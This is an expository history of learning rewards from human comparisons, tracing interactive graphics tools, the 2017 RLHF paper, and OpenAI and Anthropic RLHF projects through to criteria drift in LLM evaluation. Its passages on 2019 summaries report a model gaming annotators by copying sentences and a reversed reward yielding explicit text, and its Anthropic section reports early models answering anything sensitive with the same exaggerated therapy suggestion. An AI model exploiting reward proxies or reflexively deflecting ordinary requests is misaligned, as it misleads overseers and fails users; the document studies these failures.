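A compromise is to ask which answer is better and by how much. Lambert describes this as the most common way to collect preferences for language models, with a scale that might run from "A is much better" to "B is much better". But developers often keep only which answer was preferred, and not by how much, when they train a reward model.

Zhilin Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA argued for keeping the strength of each preference in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2025). They multiplied each comparison's training error by that strength, so a strong preference counted as much as several weak ones. This produced a somewhat better reward model than ordinary Bradley–Terry training, and combining the comparisons with separate ratings of the same answers worked better still.

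In the earlier experiments with search results and photographs, people used "definitely" inconsistently and gained nothing from marking the size of a difference, which is a reason for caution. A noisy signal can still help when a model learns from thousands of examples. But if one annotator says "much better" far more often than another, weighting by strength gives that annotator more influence over the model, and this brings back the problem of personal scales that comparisons were supposed to avoid.

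### Choosing a format

Comparisons work better when items are close in quality, only their order matters, and judges use scales differently. Ratings work better when there are too many items to compare, when the items differ greatly in quality, or when an item has to meet a fixed standard. Ratings also suit projects that need only an average over many judgements, as in the translation contest.

*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) combines ratings and comparisons in one model. It treats a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item whose score the model learns from the data. Rating an item above this neutral level counts as preferring it to the imaginary one, so ratings and comparisons share a scale. In simulations with a fixed budget, the combination did better than either format alone when the order of the best items mattered most and active learning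 directed the comparisons towards those items. For example, quick ratings could rule out most of 1,000 videos, and comparisons could then rank the fifty that had all received top marks.

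## 2006 to 2017: the documented route to learning rewards from human preferences

RLHF also relies on comparisons, and the researchers who designed the method behind its reward models recorded their sources. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which was better. They write that they use the same basic approach as a robotics group in France, and that their way of asking for judgements closely follows work at Oregon State University. The French group had drawn on an earlier tool for computer-graphics artists, in which people chose between pictures, and the documented route begins with that tool.

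### Choosing between two pictures

An artist who wants a surface to look like metal may have to set several numbers that interact in confusing ways. *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* (Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, 2007) describes a program that searches for the right settings. It shows the artist two images of a sphere, and the artist picks the better one. The program uses Thurstone's model of comparisons to estimate how much the artist would like every other setting, and how uncertain each estimate is. It then chooses new images and asks again.

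The artist needs only one good setting, so Brochu and colleagues avoided asking about settings the artist would never use by choosing images by expected improvement. This is the average amount by which a new setting would beat the best so far, counting a worse result as zero. Suppose the best setting so far is worth 10. A setting that is equally likely to be worth 6 or 13 has an expected improvement of 1.5, even though its average value is only 9.5. A setting that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10 is more uncertain, but its expected improvement is zero because it cannot beat the best one. A program that always chose the most uncertain setting would still show the artist the second of these.

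Five people used the program to find a given material among 38. The program chose images in one of three ways, with 50 trials for each, and neither the users nor the experimenter knew which one it was using. Users needed 8.6 choices on average with expected improvement, 17.9 when the program showed the most uncertain settings, and 18.4 when it spread its images randomly over the possible settings.

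Brochu, Brochu and de Freitas (2010), in *A Bayesian Interactive Optimization Approach to Procedural Animation Design*, adapted the program to animations of smoke. Users had felt that choosing between two animations at a time was inefficient, so the new version could show four. The researchers tested several versions by asking people to find a given animation:

| | Animations viewed | Error in the settings chosen |
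|---|---|---|
| Rate one at a time | 28.4 | 0.31 |
| Choose between two | 14.4 | 0.36 |
| Compare four | 24.9 | 0.22 |

Brochu and colleagues conclude that preferences make the best use of people's time. Choosing between pairs of animations halved the number people had to watch. The evidence on accuracy is weaker, because errors varied so much between sessions that chance could explain how the methods ranked.

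Users of the 2010 program could also set any slider by hand or limit its range, and they stopped when they liked the result. The program learned from earlier sessions which kinds of smoke people tend to want. When it used what it had learned, users needed 6.5 rounds on average instead of 11.3, though practice may have helped because these sessions came second.

### Robots that nobody could demonstrate

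The French group wanted to train swarms of robots. A designer may know how a swarm should behave without knowing what to reward each robot for, and may be unable to demonstrate the behaviour. The designer can still tell whether one attempt is better than another, and *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) uses such judgements to train the robot. The robot demonstrates a behaviour, an expert judges whether it is better than the best one so far, and the program uses the answer to choose the next demonstration.

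The program describes each attempt by the share of time the robot spends in each kind of situation. It multiplies each share by a weight and adds up the results to score the attempt. Suppose a robot spends 70 percent of one attempt moving freely and 30 percent pushing against a wall, and 40 and 60 percent of another. If the expert prefers the attempt with more movement, then

0.7a + 0.3b > 0.4a + 0.6b

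where a is the weight for moving and b the weight for pushing. This means that a must be larger than b. Each answer rules out more weights, and the program looks for a new behaviour that might beat the best one under the weights that remain. This resembles expected improvement, and Akrour and colleagues name the 2007 graphics tool as one of two inspirations for it. The other was a method for online recommendations.

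In their experiments, a program answered in place of a human expert in two simulations. In one, it preferred whichever course of drug treatment left the patient with the lowest total of tumour size and toxicity. After about 15 rankings, the method did as well as one that had started with an expert's demonstration.

Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, then allowed for mistakes in people's choices. They assumed that people always choose correctly when the difference in quality between two behaviours is large, and come closer to guessing as it shrinks. When the program underestimated the competence of simulated users, it learned more slowly and kept showing them poor behaviours that were hard to tell apart, so they made more mistakes.

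A program again gave most of the answers in these experiments. In one test, a small humanoid robot, Nao, learned tasks such as raising its hand, but the paper does not identify who judged its attempts. Akrour and colleagues write on their conference poster that all the experts, including themselves, made mistakes, so people had evidently tried the method.

Akrour and colleagues use the name "interactive learning and optimization" for their own work, the graphics tools and Knox's TAMER. They credit the 2007 and 2010 graphics papers as the first such work they knew of. This credit is the clearest documented link between interactive software and the 2017 method.

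### Short clips and disagreement

Akrour's experts had to watch whole attempts. In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli proposed showing a person two short runs that begin from the same situation and asking which is closer to the behaviour they want. A run lasted ten or twenty simulation steps in most of their tasks, and a few seconds of riding in a bicycle task.

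Wilson and colleagues adapted query by committee to choose the pairs. Their program draws two ways of controlling the robot that both fit the answers so far, and estimates how differently they would behave from a given starting point. If the difference is large enough, it has a person choose between the two runs, which also avoids comparisons between runs that look alike. A slower method chose the pair whose answer would most change the program's estimate of the desired behavior. In a task where a weak car must rock itself out of a valley, 50 queries chosen this way worked as well as more than 500 random ones. Choosing queries carefully made little difference in the tasks with the bicycle and a swinging two-part robot.

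A program answered all these queries too, by comparing each run with a target behaviour the researchers had designed. Wilson and colleagues argued, plausibly, that people would find pairs of short runs intuitive and manageable, but did not test this. Real people had used the graphics tools, but simulated experts largely replaced human users when the approach moved to robots.

### How the 2017 method works

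Christiano and colleagues returned to using people as teachers and replaced their predecessors' simpler models with neural networks. An agent needs thousands of hours of play to learn an Atari game, far more than anyone could watch. People therefore judged less than 1 percent of the agent's behaviour, and a reward model trained on their judgements scored the rest.

Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts and learns to increase the reward that the reward model predicts. The program shows pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour to people, who choose one clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell". The program discards the "can't tell" pairs. The reward model trains on the other answers as they arrive.

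People judge whole clips, but the agent needs a reward at every step. Christiano and colleagues connected the two by adding up the predicted rewards within each clip:

probability that clip 1 wins = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the totals for the two clips, so this is the Bradley–Terry formula with each total as a score. Suppose the reward model assigns rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to the three moments in clip 1, and 0.1, 0.1 and −0.2 to the three in clip 2. The totals are 1 and 0, so the model predicts that people will choose clip 1 about 73 percent of the time. If someone chooses clip 2, training lowers the rewards in clip 1 and raises those in clip 2. A single answer does not show which moment made the difference, but if people keep choosing against clips in which the robot falls over, the reward for falling will end up low.

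The formula assigns almost no probability to a mistake about an obvious pair. If the totals differ by 10, it gives the worse clip about one chance in 22,000 of being chosen, so a single accidental answer could distort the reward model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, which gives the worse clip at least a 5 percent chance. In the example, this reduces the training penalty for the mistake (minus the logarithm of its predicted probability) from 10 to 3. The 2014 French model had assumed that people never make mistakes about obvious pairs.

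To choose queries, Christiano and colleagues usually trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers. The program started with ten times as many pairs as it needed and showed people those on which the models' predictions varied most. A pair is a good query if the models give clip 1 a 90, 50 and 10 percent chance of being preferred, but a poor one if all three give it a 50 percent chance, since the clips may be equally good. Their paper cites 2014 work on robots by Christian Daniel and colleagues for this technique.

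### What the contractors did

Contractors gave most of the answers. People answered 700 queries for each simulated robot and 5,500 for each of seven Atari games. Each answer took three to five seconds on average, so a robot needed less than an hour of their time and a game about five hours. At the US minimum wage, five hours cost about $36, and the computing cost about $25. Christiano and colleagues concluded that reducing the number of queries further would bring diminishing returns. The low cost also gave them little reason to try to make each teacher more effective, which had been a main concern of interactive machine learning.

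With 700 answers, the robots generally did almost as well as robots trained on the tasks' real rewards. For the games, the researchers hid the on-screen score so that the agent could not learn the reward from it. The games were harder than the robot tasks, but agents still improved substantially at most of them. The agent that people trained to play Q*bert never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

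Christiano and colleagues also trained agents with a simulated oracle, which always preferred the clip with the higher real reward. For robots, human answers ranged from half as efficient as the oracle's to equally efficient. For games, 5,500 human answers often worked about as well as 3,300 from the oracle. The researchers suggest that human answers did less well because contractors made mistakes, judged by different standards, and worked at uneven rates. A contractor who answers hundreds of queries in one burst sees only how the agent behaves at that stage of its training. One robot's progress was irregular because a contractor had departed from the usual schedule.

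People sometimes taught better than the oracle. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it rarely earns the real reward. The contractors also preferred clips in which the agent was getting closer to passing a car, so it received useful feedback earlier. These comparisons are rough, however, because each result with human answers comes from a single training run.

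The contractors mostly applied someone else's rules, although the paper's title refers to human preferences. For a one-legged hopping robot, the instructions told them to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break ties by its height. For the games, contractors played for five minutes and then chose the clip in which "better things happen", using a short list of good and bad events. These instructions left little room for the concept evolution that Kulesza and colleagues had studied.

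The researchers themselves taught three behaviours for which no reward existed. They gave 900 answers in under an hour to train the hopping robot to do backflips and land upright each time. They also trained a two-legged robot to move forward on one leg, and a driver in Enduro to stay level with the other cars. This part of the work comes closest to interactive machine learning, because the researchers had their own goals and could see whether the agent was reaching them.

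### Testing the parts

Christiano and colleagues repeated the training, changing one part of the method at a time. When they collected all the answers at the beginning, the agents did badly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. This is likely because clips of a beginner missing the ball give a reward model little information about how to win a rally. The researchers conclude that "human feedback needs to be intertwined with RL learning".

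Crayons had the same kind of cycle but used it to show users where to paint next. In the tests of the 2017 method, the oracle gave all the answers, so the improvement came from having fresh clips to judge and did not depend on a teacher seeing what had changed. The contractors also could not choose their clips, and nothing showed them the effect of any single answer.

Choosing queries by disagreement gave mixed results and was worse than choosing them at random in some tasks. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation. They would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be, as the French group had tried to do, but left this to future work. The 2007 graphics study had also found that asking about the most uncertain images was hardly better than asking at random.

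The researchers say they used comparisons because people gave them much more consistently than scores, but they publish no measurements of this. They did test whether a reward model learns better from the oracle's choices or from its exact scores. Choices worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varied so widely, but neither was consistently better on the games. Since the oracle never contradicts itself, the advantage of comparisons on the robot tasks has nothing to do with human inconsistency.

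The researchers chose the clip length by timing raters. With very short clips, raters spent a while just working out what was happening. With longer ones, the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to the clip's length. The researchers used the shortest clips for which the time grew this way.

### The rest of the reference list

Christiano and colleagues also cite work closer to human-computer interaction, most of it in a single sentence about optimising with human preferences outside reinforcement learning. It covers the 2010 smoke program and several examples of interactive evolution. In interactive evolution, software produces variations on a design, a person picks the ones they like, and the software alters and combines these to make the next set. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2008), presented at CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction, describes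 a website where people evolve pictures. After seven years, more than 1,000 users had evolved almost 10,000 images, according to Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment*.

Judging one variation after another is tiring. *Introducing Machine Learning Within an Interactive Evolutionary Design Environment* (Machwe and Parmee, 2006) used machine learning to reduce this burden in a bridge design program that combined engineering criteria with the designer's sense of beauty. *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues, 2006) trained models to predict the user's scores so that the user had less to judge. A reward model similarly predicts human judgments so that people have to make fewer of them. But of these two papers, Christiano and colleagues cite only the first, and only as an example from another setting, so the similarity is not evidence that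 they borrowed the idea.

Hideyuki Takagi, one of Kamalian's co-authors, wrote a survey of interactive evolution that Fails and Olsen cite in their work on Crayons. Interactive evolution could therefore have influenced both Crayons and the 2017 method. In all three, a person's judgements guide a search over many rounds. That feature is very general, though, and neither the Crayons team nor the 2017 team credits interactive evolution with any specific technique.

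In TAMER, a more closely related method, a person watches the agent and sends it positive or negative signals. TAMER learns to predict the person's reward, attributing each signal to the agent's last few actions because people take a moment to react. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that TAMER also learns a reward function, but they consider the French group's algorithm more similar to theirs and TAMER's tasks much simpler. They cite three works by Knox, including a 2013 sequel with Peter Stone on taking later rewards into account. It appeared at Intelligent User Interfaces, a conference that spans human-computer interaction and artificial intelligence.

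A year after that sequel, Knox co-wrote the review of interactive machine learning with Amershi, Cakmak and Kulesza. Christiano and colleagues do not cite the review. They also do not cite Crayons, CueFlik, Horvitz's work on mixed-initiative interfaces, Cakmak's experiments with robot learners or Kulesza's studies of labelling and explanation. They knew Knox's research on algorithms that learn from human reward, but there is no sign that they used his co-authors' user studies.

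Another connection is Jan Leike, the 2017 paper's second author, who had co-written a paper for a 2016 workshop called "Future of Interactive Learning Machines". That paper was about agents that are penalized for observing their rewards, and the 2017 paper cites it for the value of a query, not for anything about users. Through Leike and Knox's publications, the team was close enough to interactive machine learning that ideas could have reached them without a citation. But they explain their choices about people by their own trials, which makes it more likely that the team arrived at those choices independently.

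### Credited ideas and new findings

The main design choices have different histories:

| Design choice | Earlier work credited in 2017 | What the 2017 experiments added |
|---|---|---|
| Learn from judgements, improve the behaviour and ask again | Akrour and colleagues | Answers are needed throughout training |
| Show pairs of short clips | Wilson and colleagues | How long a clip should be |
| Turn choices into rewards | Bradley and Terry | Allowing for random answers helps |
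| Ask where the models disagree | Daniel and colleagues | This can be worse than asking at random |
| Use comparisons instead of scores | None for this choice | People are more consistent, and robots learn better |

The cycle of judging and improving has the best-documented link to interactive software, because the French group credited the graphics tools. Asking about cases where models disagree has a separate history in active learning, as Wilson and colleagues show by citing query by committee directly.

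Later systems dropped much of the graphics tools' interface. Artists in 2010 could compare four animations, adjust the sliders themselves and stop when they were satisfied. The French group asked people only whether a new attempt was better than the best so far. The contractors in 2017 could choose a clip, call a tie or say that they couldn't tell, and the researchers decided when training was finished.

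## 2019 to 2022: human feedback for language models

In the 2017 experiments, a contractor could judge a hopping robot by how far to the right it had moved, but there is no such rule for judging text. If one summary of a news story leaves out the main point and another includes it but gets a name wrong, sensible people will disagree about which is better. Between 2019 and 2022, three projects at OpenAI and one at Anthropic adapted the 2017 method to language models. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had both worked on the 2017 paper. Christiano is an author of all three OpenAI papers, and Amodei is an author of the first two and of Anthropic's. The projects differed most in how they organised the judging.

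### A model that learned to copy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. They also trained it to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Freelancers working through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, read each passage with four possible continuations or summaries and picked the best. Offering four options made better use of the effort of reading each passage.

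The researchers had first tried ratings from 1 to 10. Good annotators used the scale differently from one another, and when most scores were 7 or 8, it was hard to catch people who gave those numbers without reading. Ratings also drifted during training, because people adjusted to the model's changing output.

The instructions for summaries were only a few lines long. They described a good summary as one that was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, and a bad one as including information not in the original. The researchers added about 100 examples they had judged themselves. Scale AI checked quality by mixing in test items that trusted annotators had already answered, and it dropped freelancers who did badly on them.

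For summaries, the software retrained the reward model 19 times while the language model trained, pausing the language model whenever the annotators fell behind. Annotators preferred the resulting model about two thirds of the time to one trained with the same number of labels, all collected at the start. For the two writing styles, updating the reward model during training made no difference, and 5,000 judgements were enough to train a model that annotators preferred to the original more than 85 percent of the time.

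After 60,000 judgements, the summarization model unexpectedly went wrong by copying whole sentences from the original, which it did 71 percent of the time for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news articles. Annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of the posts and 84 percent of the articles, but they liked the first three sentences of the original even better.

Copying is an easy way to be accurate. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries of each kind, 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries contained no false statements, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. The instructions told annotators to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The researchers suspect that some annotators mainly checked for copied sentences, because this is much faster than checking facts. They conclude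 that the annotators were judging something other than the quality the researchers wanted the model to learn.

The fast cycle made this mismatch harder to notice. By the time Scale AI identified a poor annotator, training might already have used some of their answers, and the researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after a run had ended. In one run, a programming error reversed the reward but left the model writing natural text. Annotators had been told to mark down sexually explicit passages, so the model soon wrote only those, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out after training had finished. They suggest giving every annotator a way to stop training, like the cord Toyota's workers pull to stop the production line.

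### Training the annotators

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to summaries of Reddit posts with larger models and a different workflow, sending annotators large batches of comparisons and retraining the models between batches. They also worked much more closely with the annotators, whom they recruited through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies.

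The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few annotators, and drafted instructions. New annotators then went through paid training. For some comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the annotators who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

On the project's own website, an annotator first read the summaries without the original post and wrote down what each seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that people might overlook once they had read the post. The annotator then read the post and rated, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better. They could also explain a decision or object to a question. Annotators could ask for help in a shared chat room or during office hours, and the researchers sometimes discussed disagreements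 with them by video call.

Stiennon and colleagues define the goal as producing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", and say they hired annotators because they could not do enough comparisons themselves. The quick feedback in this project therefore went to the annotators, to teach them to apply the researchers' standard. The software in Crayons adapted to its user within seconds, whereas this model was updated only with each new batch of comparisons. The team trained four generations of reward models, the first on about 10,800 comparisons and the last on about 65,000.

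The researchers also watched for gradual changes in the annotators' criteria. Most batches included comparisons between human-written summaries and those of a model trained to imitate them, and each kind won a roughly constant share. This check could reveal a general shift in favour of one kind of summary, but not changes that cancelled out, such as some annotators becoming stricter about accuracy while others became more lenient.

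Annotators preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65 percent of the time, after a correction for length. They also gave low ratings to summaries that simply copied text from Reddit posts, whereas the 2019 annotators had preferred a post's first three sentences to the human-written summary for 97 percent of posts. The new team had also selected better posts and set different length limits, so annotator training may not explain the whole change.

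For news articles, annotators still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summaries. The researchers examined 20 cases of strong preference and found the choices reasonable. Thirteen of the human-written summaries omitted a key point, and ten added information that was not in the article, probably because news sites had written them as highlights to accompany it. The 2019 annotators may therefore have been partly right about the news summaries too.

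### Ranking answers and chatting with a model

InstructGPT was built to answer customers' requests, so its annotators had to judge much more than summaries. Ouyang and colleagues chose contractors by testing how well they recognised sensitive text, how often their rankings matched the researchers' and how well they wrote answers to delicate requests. They also asked candidates for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive text.

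The contractors first wrote model answers for the language model to imitate. Later, they scored each of the model's answers from 1 to 7 and marked problems such as violent content or a failure to follow the request. They then ranked between four and nine answers, with ties allowed. A ranking of nine gives 36 pairs, but the pairs overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled them together with pairs from other rankings, the reward model overfitted, so they put all the pairs from one request into the same training step.

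The contractors had to guess what a customer had meant, and skipped requests that were too unclear. They could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a chat room. The researchers decided what the contractors should put first, which was helpfulness during training and truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. Most comparisons involved answers from models that had only learned by imitation, so there was little repeated judging and retraining.

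Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic gave annotators more freedom in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The annotators, most of whom worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, chatted with a model about whatever they liked. At each turn they saw two possible replies and chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from that reply. The researchers largely let annotators decide what "helpful" meant. They selected regular annotators for the quality and variety of their writing in the chats, without checking whether the annotators' choices matched the researchers' own.

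In a separate task, annotators tried to provoke harmful responses and chose the more harmful of two replies. This helped explore how badly the model could behave, but the data contained few examples of good responses later in such conversations. Early models learned to give the same exaggerated reply to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed even slight displeasure. Bai and colleagues advise having annotators choose the better reply instead. As with CueFlik's displays, the design of the task affected what the model could learn.

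For about five weeks, the team put new models into the chat roughly once a week. They tested whether this helped by training one model on about 44,000 comparisons from the earliest stage, and another on the same number drawn equally from three stages. Annotators clearly preferred the second model. Fresh comparisons are useful because a reward model becomes less reliable as the language model learns to produce answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. In the 2020 project, training a language model too far towards high reward-model scores made its summaries worse.

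### How often people agreed

The agreement rates in the four papers need adjusting before anyone can compare them. People who choose at random agree 25 percent of the time when there are four options and 50 percent when there are two. A simple correction is

(agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

which is 0 for random choices and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Project | Who agreed | Agreement | Corrected |
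|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with each other | About 61% | 0.48 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researchers with annotators | 38–46% | 0.17–0.28 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 73% | 0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with annotators | 77% | 0.54 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators with each other | 73% | 0.45 |
| Bai and colleagues | Researchers with annotators | 63% | 0.26 |

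The 2019 range covers two sets of figures because the paper's text and appendix differ. Even the higher figure is far below the one for 2020. Researchers agreed with each other about equally often in both projects, which suggests that the training brought annotators closer to the researchers' standard. However, the 77 percent comes from one set of comparisons. The estimate for all the 2020 training data is 73 percent, or 0.46 after correction. Researchers who had discussed a comparison agreed about 95 percent of the time, so much of the disagreement came from criteria they had not yet settled.

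Anthropic's reward model learned despite the low figure. On about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did. Training on many people's choices can average out individual mistakes but not shared ones. Anthropic's annotators, for example, often preferred replies with web links that did not work.

Stiennon and colleagues also had to choose between better labels and more of them. Taking the majority of three annotators' choices raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 percent, but the team usually collected one judgement per comparison to cover more summaries. Excluding the annotators who agreed least with the others did not improve the reward model.

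### What the papers cite

The three OpenAI papers cite no research on interactive machine learning from the field of human-computer interaction. The 2019 paper mentions "a long history of work learning such models from humans through interaction", but the works it cites there are recent ones on deep learning. Its references closest to that research are an interactive summarisation tool by Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, which learns from a user's preferences, and several papers on active learning in batches.

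Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward model to research on ranking search results, including Thorsten Joachims's work on learning from users' clicks. Ouyang and colleagues call the design of interfaces for annotators "an interesting human-computer interaction problem", but cite no work from that field on the subject. All three papers cite a chatbot by Hancock and colleagues that asks people what it should have said and learns from their answers, an approach close in spirit to interactive machine learning. The related-work section of Anthropic's paper covers other language models and safety research, but not human-computer interaction.

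The OpenAI papers also cite the 2017 method, so their documented link to the interactive graphics tools still runs through that paper and the French robotics group. But the 2020 team says it adopted batches and closer contact with annotators because of what went wrong in 2019, so it probably learned the importance of teaching the teachers from its own experience.

### Compared with the interactive tradition

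The second column of this table combines features of several earlier systems, and no single system had all of them.

| | Interactive tradition | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who teaches? | Usually the end user | Freelancers | Contractors trained by the researchers | About 40 screened contractors | Lightly vetted online workers |
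| How long before the model changes? | Seconds | Up to a few thousand labels | A large batch of labels | No regular cycle | About a week |
| Does the teacher see what a correction did? | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Can the teacher revise past answers? | Often | No option described | No option described | No option described | No option described |
| What can the teacher say beyond a choice? | Features, reasons, costs of errors | Nothing | Confidence, interpretations, explanations | Scores, problems, model answers | Strength of preference, messages in the chat |
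| Who decides to stop? | The user | The researchers | The researchers | The researchers | The researchers |

Annotators could often give more information than reward models were trained on. The 2020 summarization reward model was trained only on which summary annotators preferred, not on their confidence ratings or explanations. Anthropic recorded how strongly people preferred a reply, but dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest alike.

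Anthropic's annotators had the role most like that of teachers in earlier interactive machine learning. They chose what to talk about, saw the conversation continue from the reply they preferred, and worked with a new model about every week. But their choice affected the next reply only by changing the conversation the model was responding to, since the model had not yet been trained on that choice.

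### The case for slow, standardised annotation

Large language models take too long to train for anyone to wait after each correction. The reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model would have taken 60 days on a computer performing a quadrillion operations a second. That was little by the standards of the field, less than 2 percent of the computation needed to train the original model. The larger summarisation model of 2020 needed the equivalent of about 320 days on a single graphics processor. Using more processors shortens the wait, but all the computation still has to be paid for.

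Even with instant training, an annotator would rarely see what a correction had done. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. At 64,000 comparisons, one more would add about 1/40,000 of a point on average, too little to distinguish from the differences between training runs. In 2019, annotators preferred the Reddit model trained on 60,000 labels to the one trained on 30,000 only 40 percent of the time, which the researchers attributed largely to noise. A brushstroke in Crayons had a visible effect because the classifier was small and had a single narrow task.

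A shared model also has to suit people who did not help train it. A musician can keep adjusting a Wekinator instrument until she likes it, and nobody else has to play it. If an annotator who likes long answers could steer a chatbot in the same way, everyone would get long answers. Giving all annotators the same instructions limits the influence of personal taste, but it increases the influence of whoever writes the instructions. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether reward models trained on some contractors' preferences could predict those of others. The models predicted the choices of contractors outside the training data 69.6 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for contractors in it. All the contractors had passed the same screening, so this result is weak evidence about the preferences of the model's users.

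Finally, researchers need data they can reuse. If everyone has answered the same kind of question under the same instructions, a team can train several reward models on the answers and work out why one is better. In 2019, the labels, the reward model and the language model all changed during a run, and a fault in any of them could spoil the rest. Ziegler and colleagues often had to switch off the live updates to find a bug. Anthropic could measure the benefit of its weekly updates only because it had stored the comparisons from each stage and could build two data sets of equal size.

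These are good reasons to retrain slowly and ask everyone the same questions, but they don't explain every difference in the table. Annotators could return to an earlier answer, or set aside doubtful cases in groups as structured labeling does, without any extra training of the model. This would take more of their time, and the team would have to record which version of an answer each model had learned from.

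### Judging in 2025 and 2026

Laboratories still buy the weekly batches of human comparisons that Lambert describes, and some collect choices from chatbot users, but models now do much of the judging. An early step was Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), in which people still judged helpfulness while a model judged harmlessness using written principles. Developers have since used models to judge many other qualities, and for mathematics and programming they can often use software that checks the answer or runs the code. Companies rarely publish what share of judgements comes from people, so outsiders cannot reliably estimate the overall figure. When a model judges, people influence the result less directly, by writing the principles it follows or supplying the examples it learned from.

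## 2023 to 2026: changing criteria and disagreement among annotators

A developer who uses a model to judge answers still has to tell it what a good answer is. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched people try to do this with EvalGen, a tool for writing automatic checks on a language model's output. People needed criteria to grade the outputs, but worked out many of them in the process of grading.

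EvalGen first has a language model suggest criteria, such as a word limit, which the developer can edit. It then generates several possible checks for each criterion. Some are short programs, and others are prompts that ask a language model to pass or fail an output. Meanwhile the developer marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the check for each criterion that best fits these marks. It measures the fit with two figures. Coverage (C) is the share of bad outputs that fail at least one check, and the false failure rate (F) is the share of good outputs that do:

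alignment = 2 × C × (1 − F) / (C + 1 − F)

In a trial on product descriptions, four checks caught 73 percent of the bad outputs but also failed 39 percent of the good ones, which gives an alignment score of 0.66. The alignment formula treats people's good and bad marks as correct, but in the user study their reasons for those marks kept changing.

Nine professionals who build software with language models used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. Most worked on a prompt for picking well-known names out of 100 tweets. Some added a criterion when they saw a new kind of mistake, and some reinterpreted a criterion they already had. Two had required everything the model extracted to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they decided it was enough if most of it was. Another was unsure whether the model should extract "Nike" from "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see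 it". One person gave outputs bad grades just to be consistent with earlier grades. The nine gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 7 when asked whether the finished checks matched their grades.

Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift" and conclude that nobody can settle all the criteria before looking at outputs. They studied nine people in short sessions and did not count how many marks people would have changed. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also reports that people refined and added criteria after seeing outputs, but raises the possibility that some of this is overfitting. For example, someone who happens to see five answers with clumsy bullet points may write a rule about bullet points that hardly matters for the next thousand answers.

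### Criteria drift and concept evolution

Kulesza and colleagues had described concept evolution, the change in a person's idea of a class during labelling, ten years earlier. The April 2024 version of the EvalGen paper does not list their study among its 59 references. It does cite Dudley and Kristensson's review of interactive machine learning and ICE, a 2014 tool for building classifiers that two of Kulesza's co-authors, Saleema Amershi and Denis Charles, worked on. The paper compares criteria drift to teachers revising their marking schemes as they read more students' work. Shankar's team therefore knew research close to the earlier finding, but probably found criteria drift by watching users.

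The two effects overlap, since in both cases people discover what they want by looking at examples. But an output can fail in several ways at once, such as by naming the wrong person and being too long. Structured labeling, which puts each item in one group, would need a separate set of groups for each criterion. Four of EvalGen's users asked to grade each criterion separately. The people who relaxed "all" to "most" may also have been lowering their standards to what the model could produce, which someone labelling existing web pages has no reason to do. A new prompt or model also produces new outputs, perhaps with new kinds of mistakes.

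Knowing about concept evolution might have improved the tool, though it would not have stopped people from changing their minds. With a group for doubtful outputs, the participant who was unsure about hashtags could have put off the decision, and the one who graded for consistency could have moved the earlier outputs instead. Having people grade the same outputs again, as Kulesza's team did with web pages, would also have shown how large the drift was.

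### Asking the same person twice

Researchers rarely repeat a question in this way. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported whether annotators agreed with themselves at a later date. One researcher interviewed for the paper said, "I don't know that that's ever been done".

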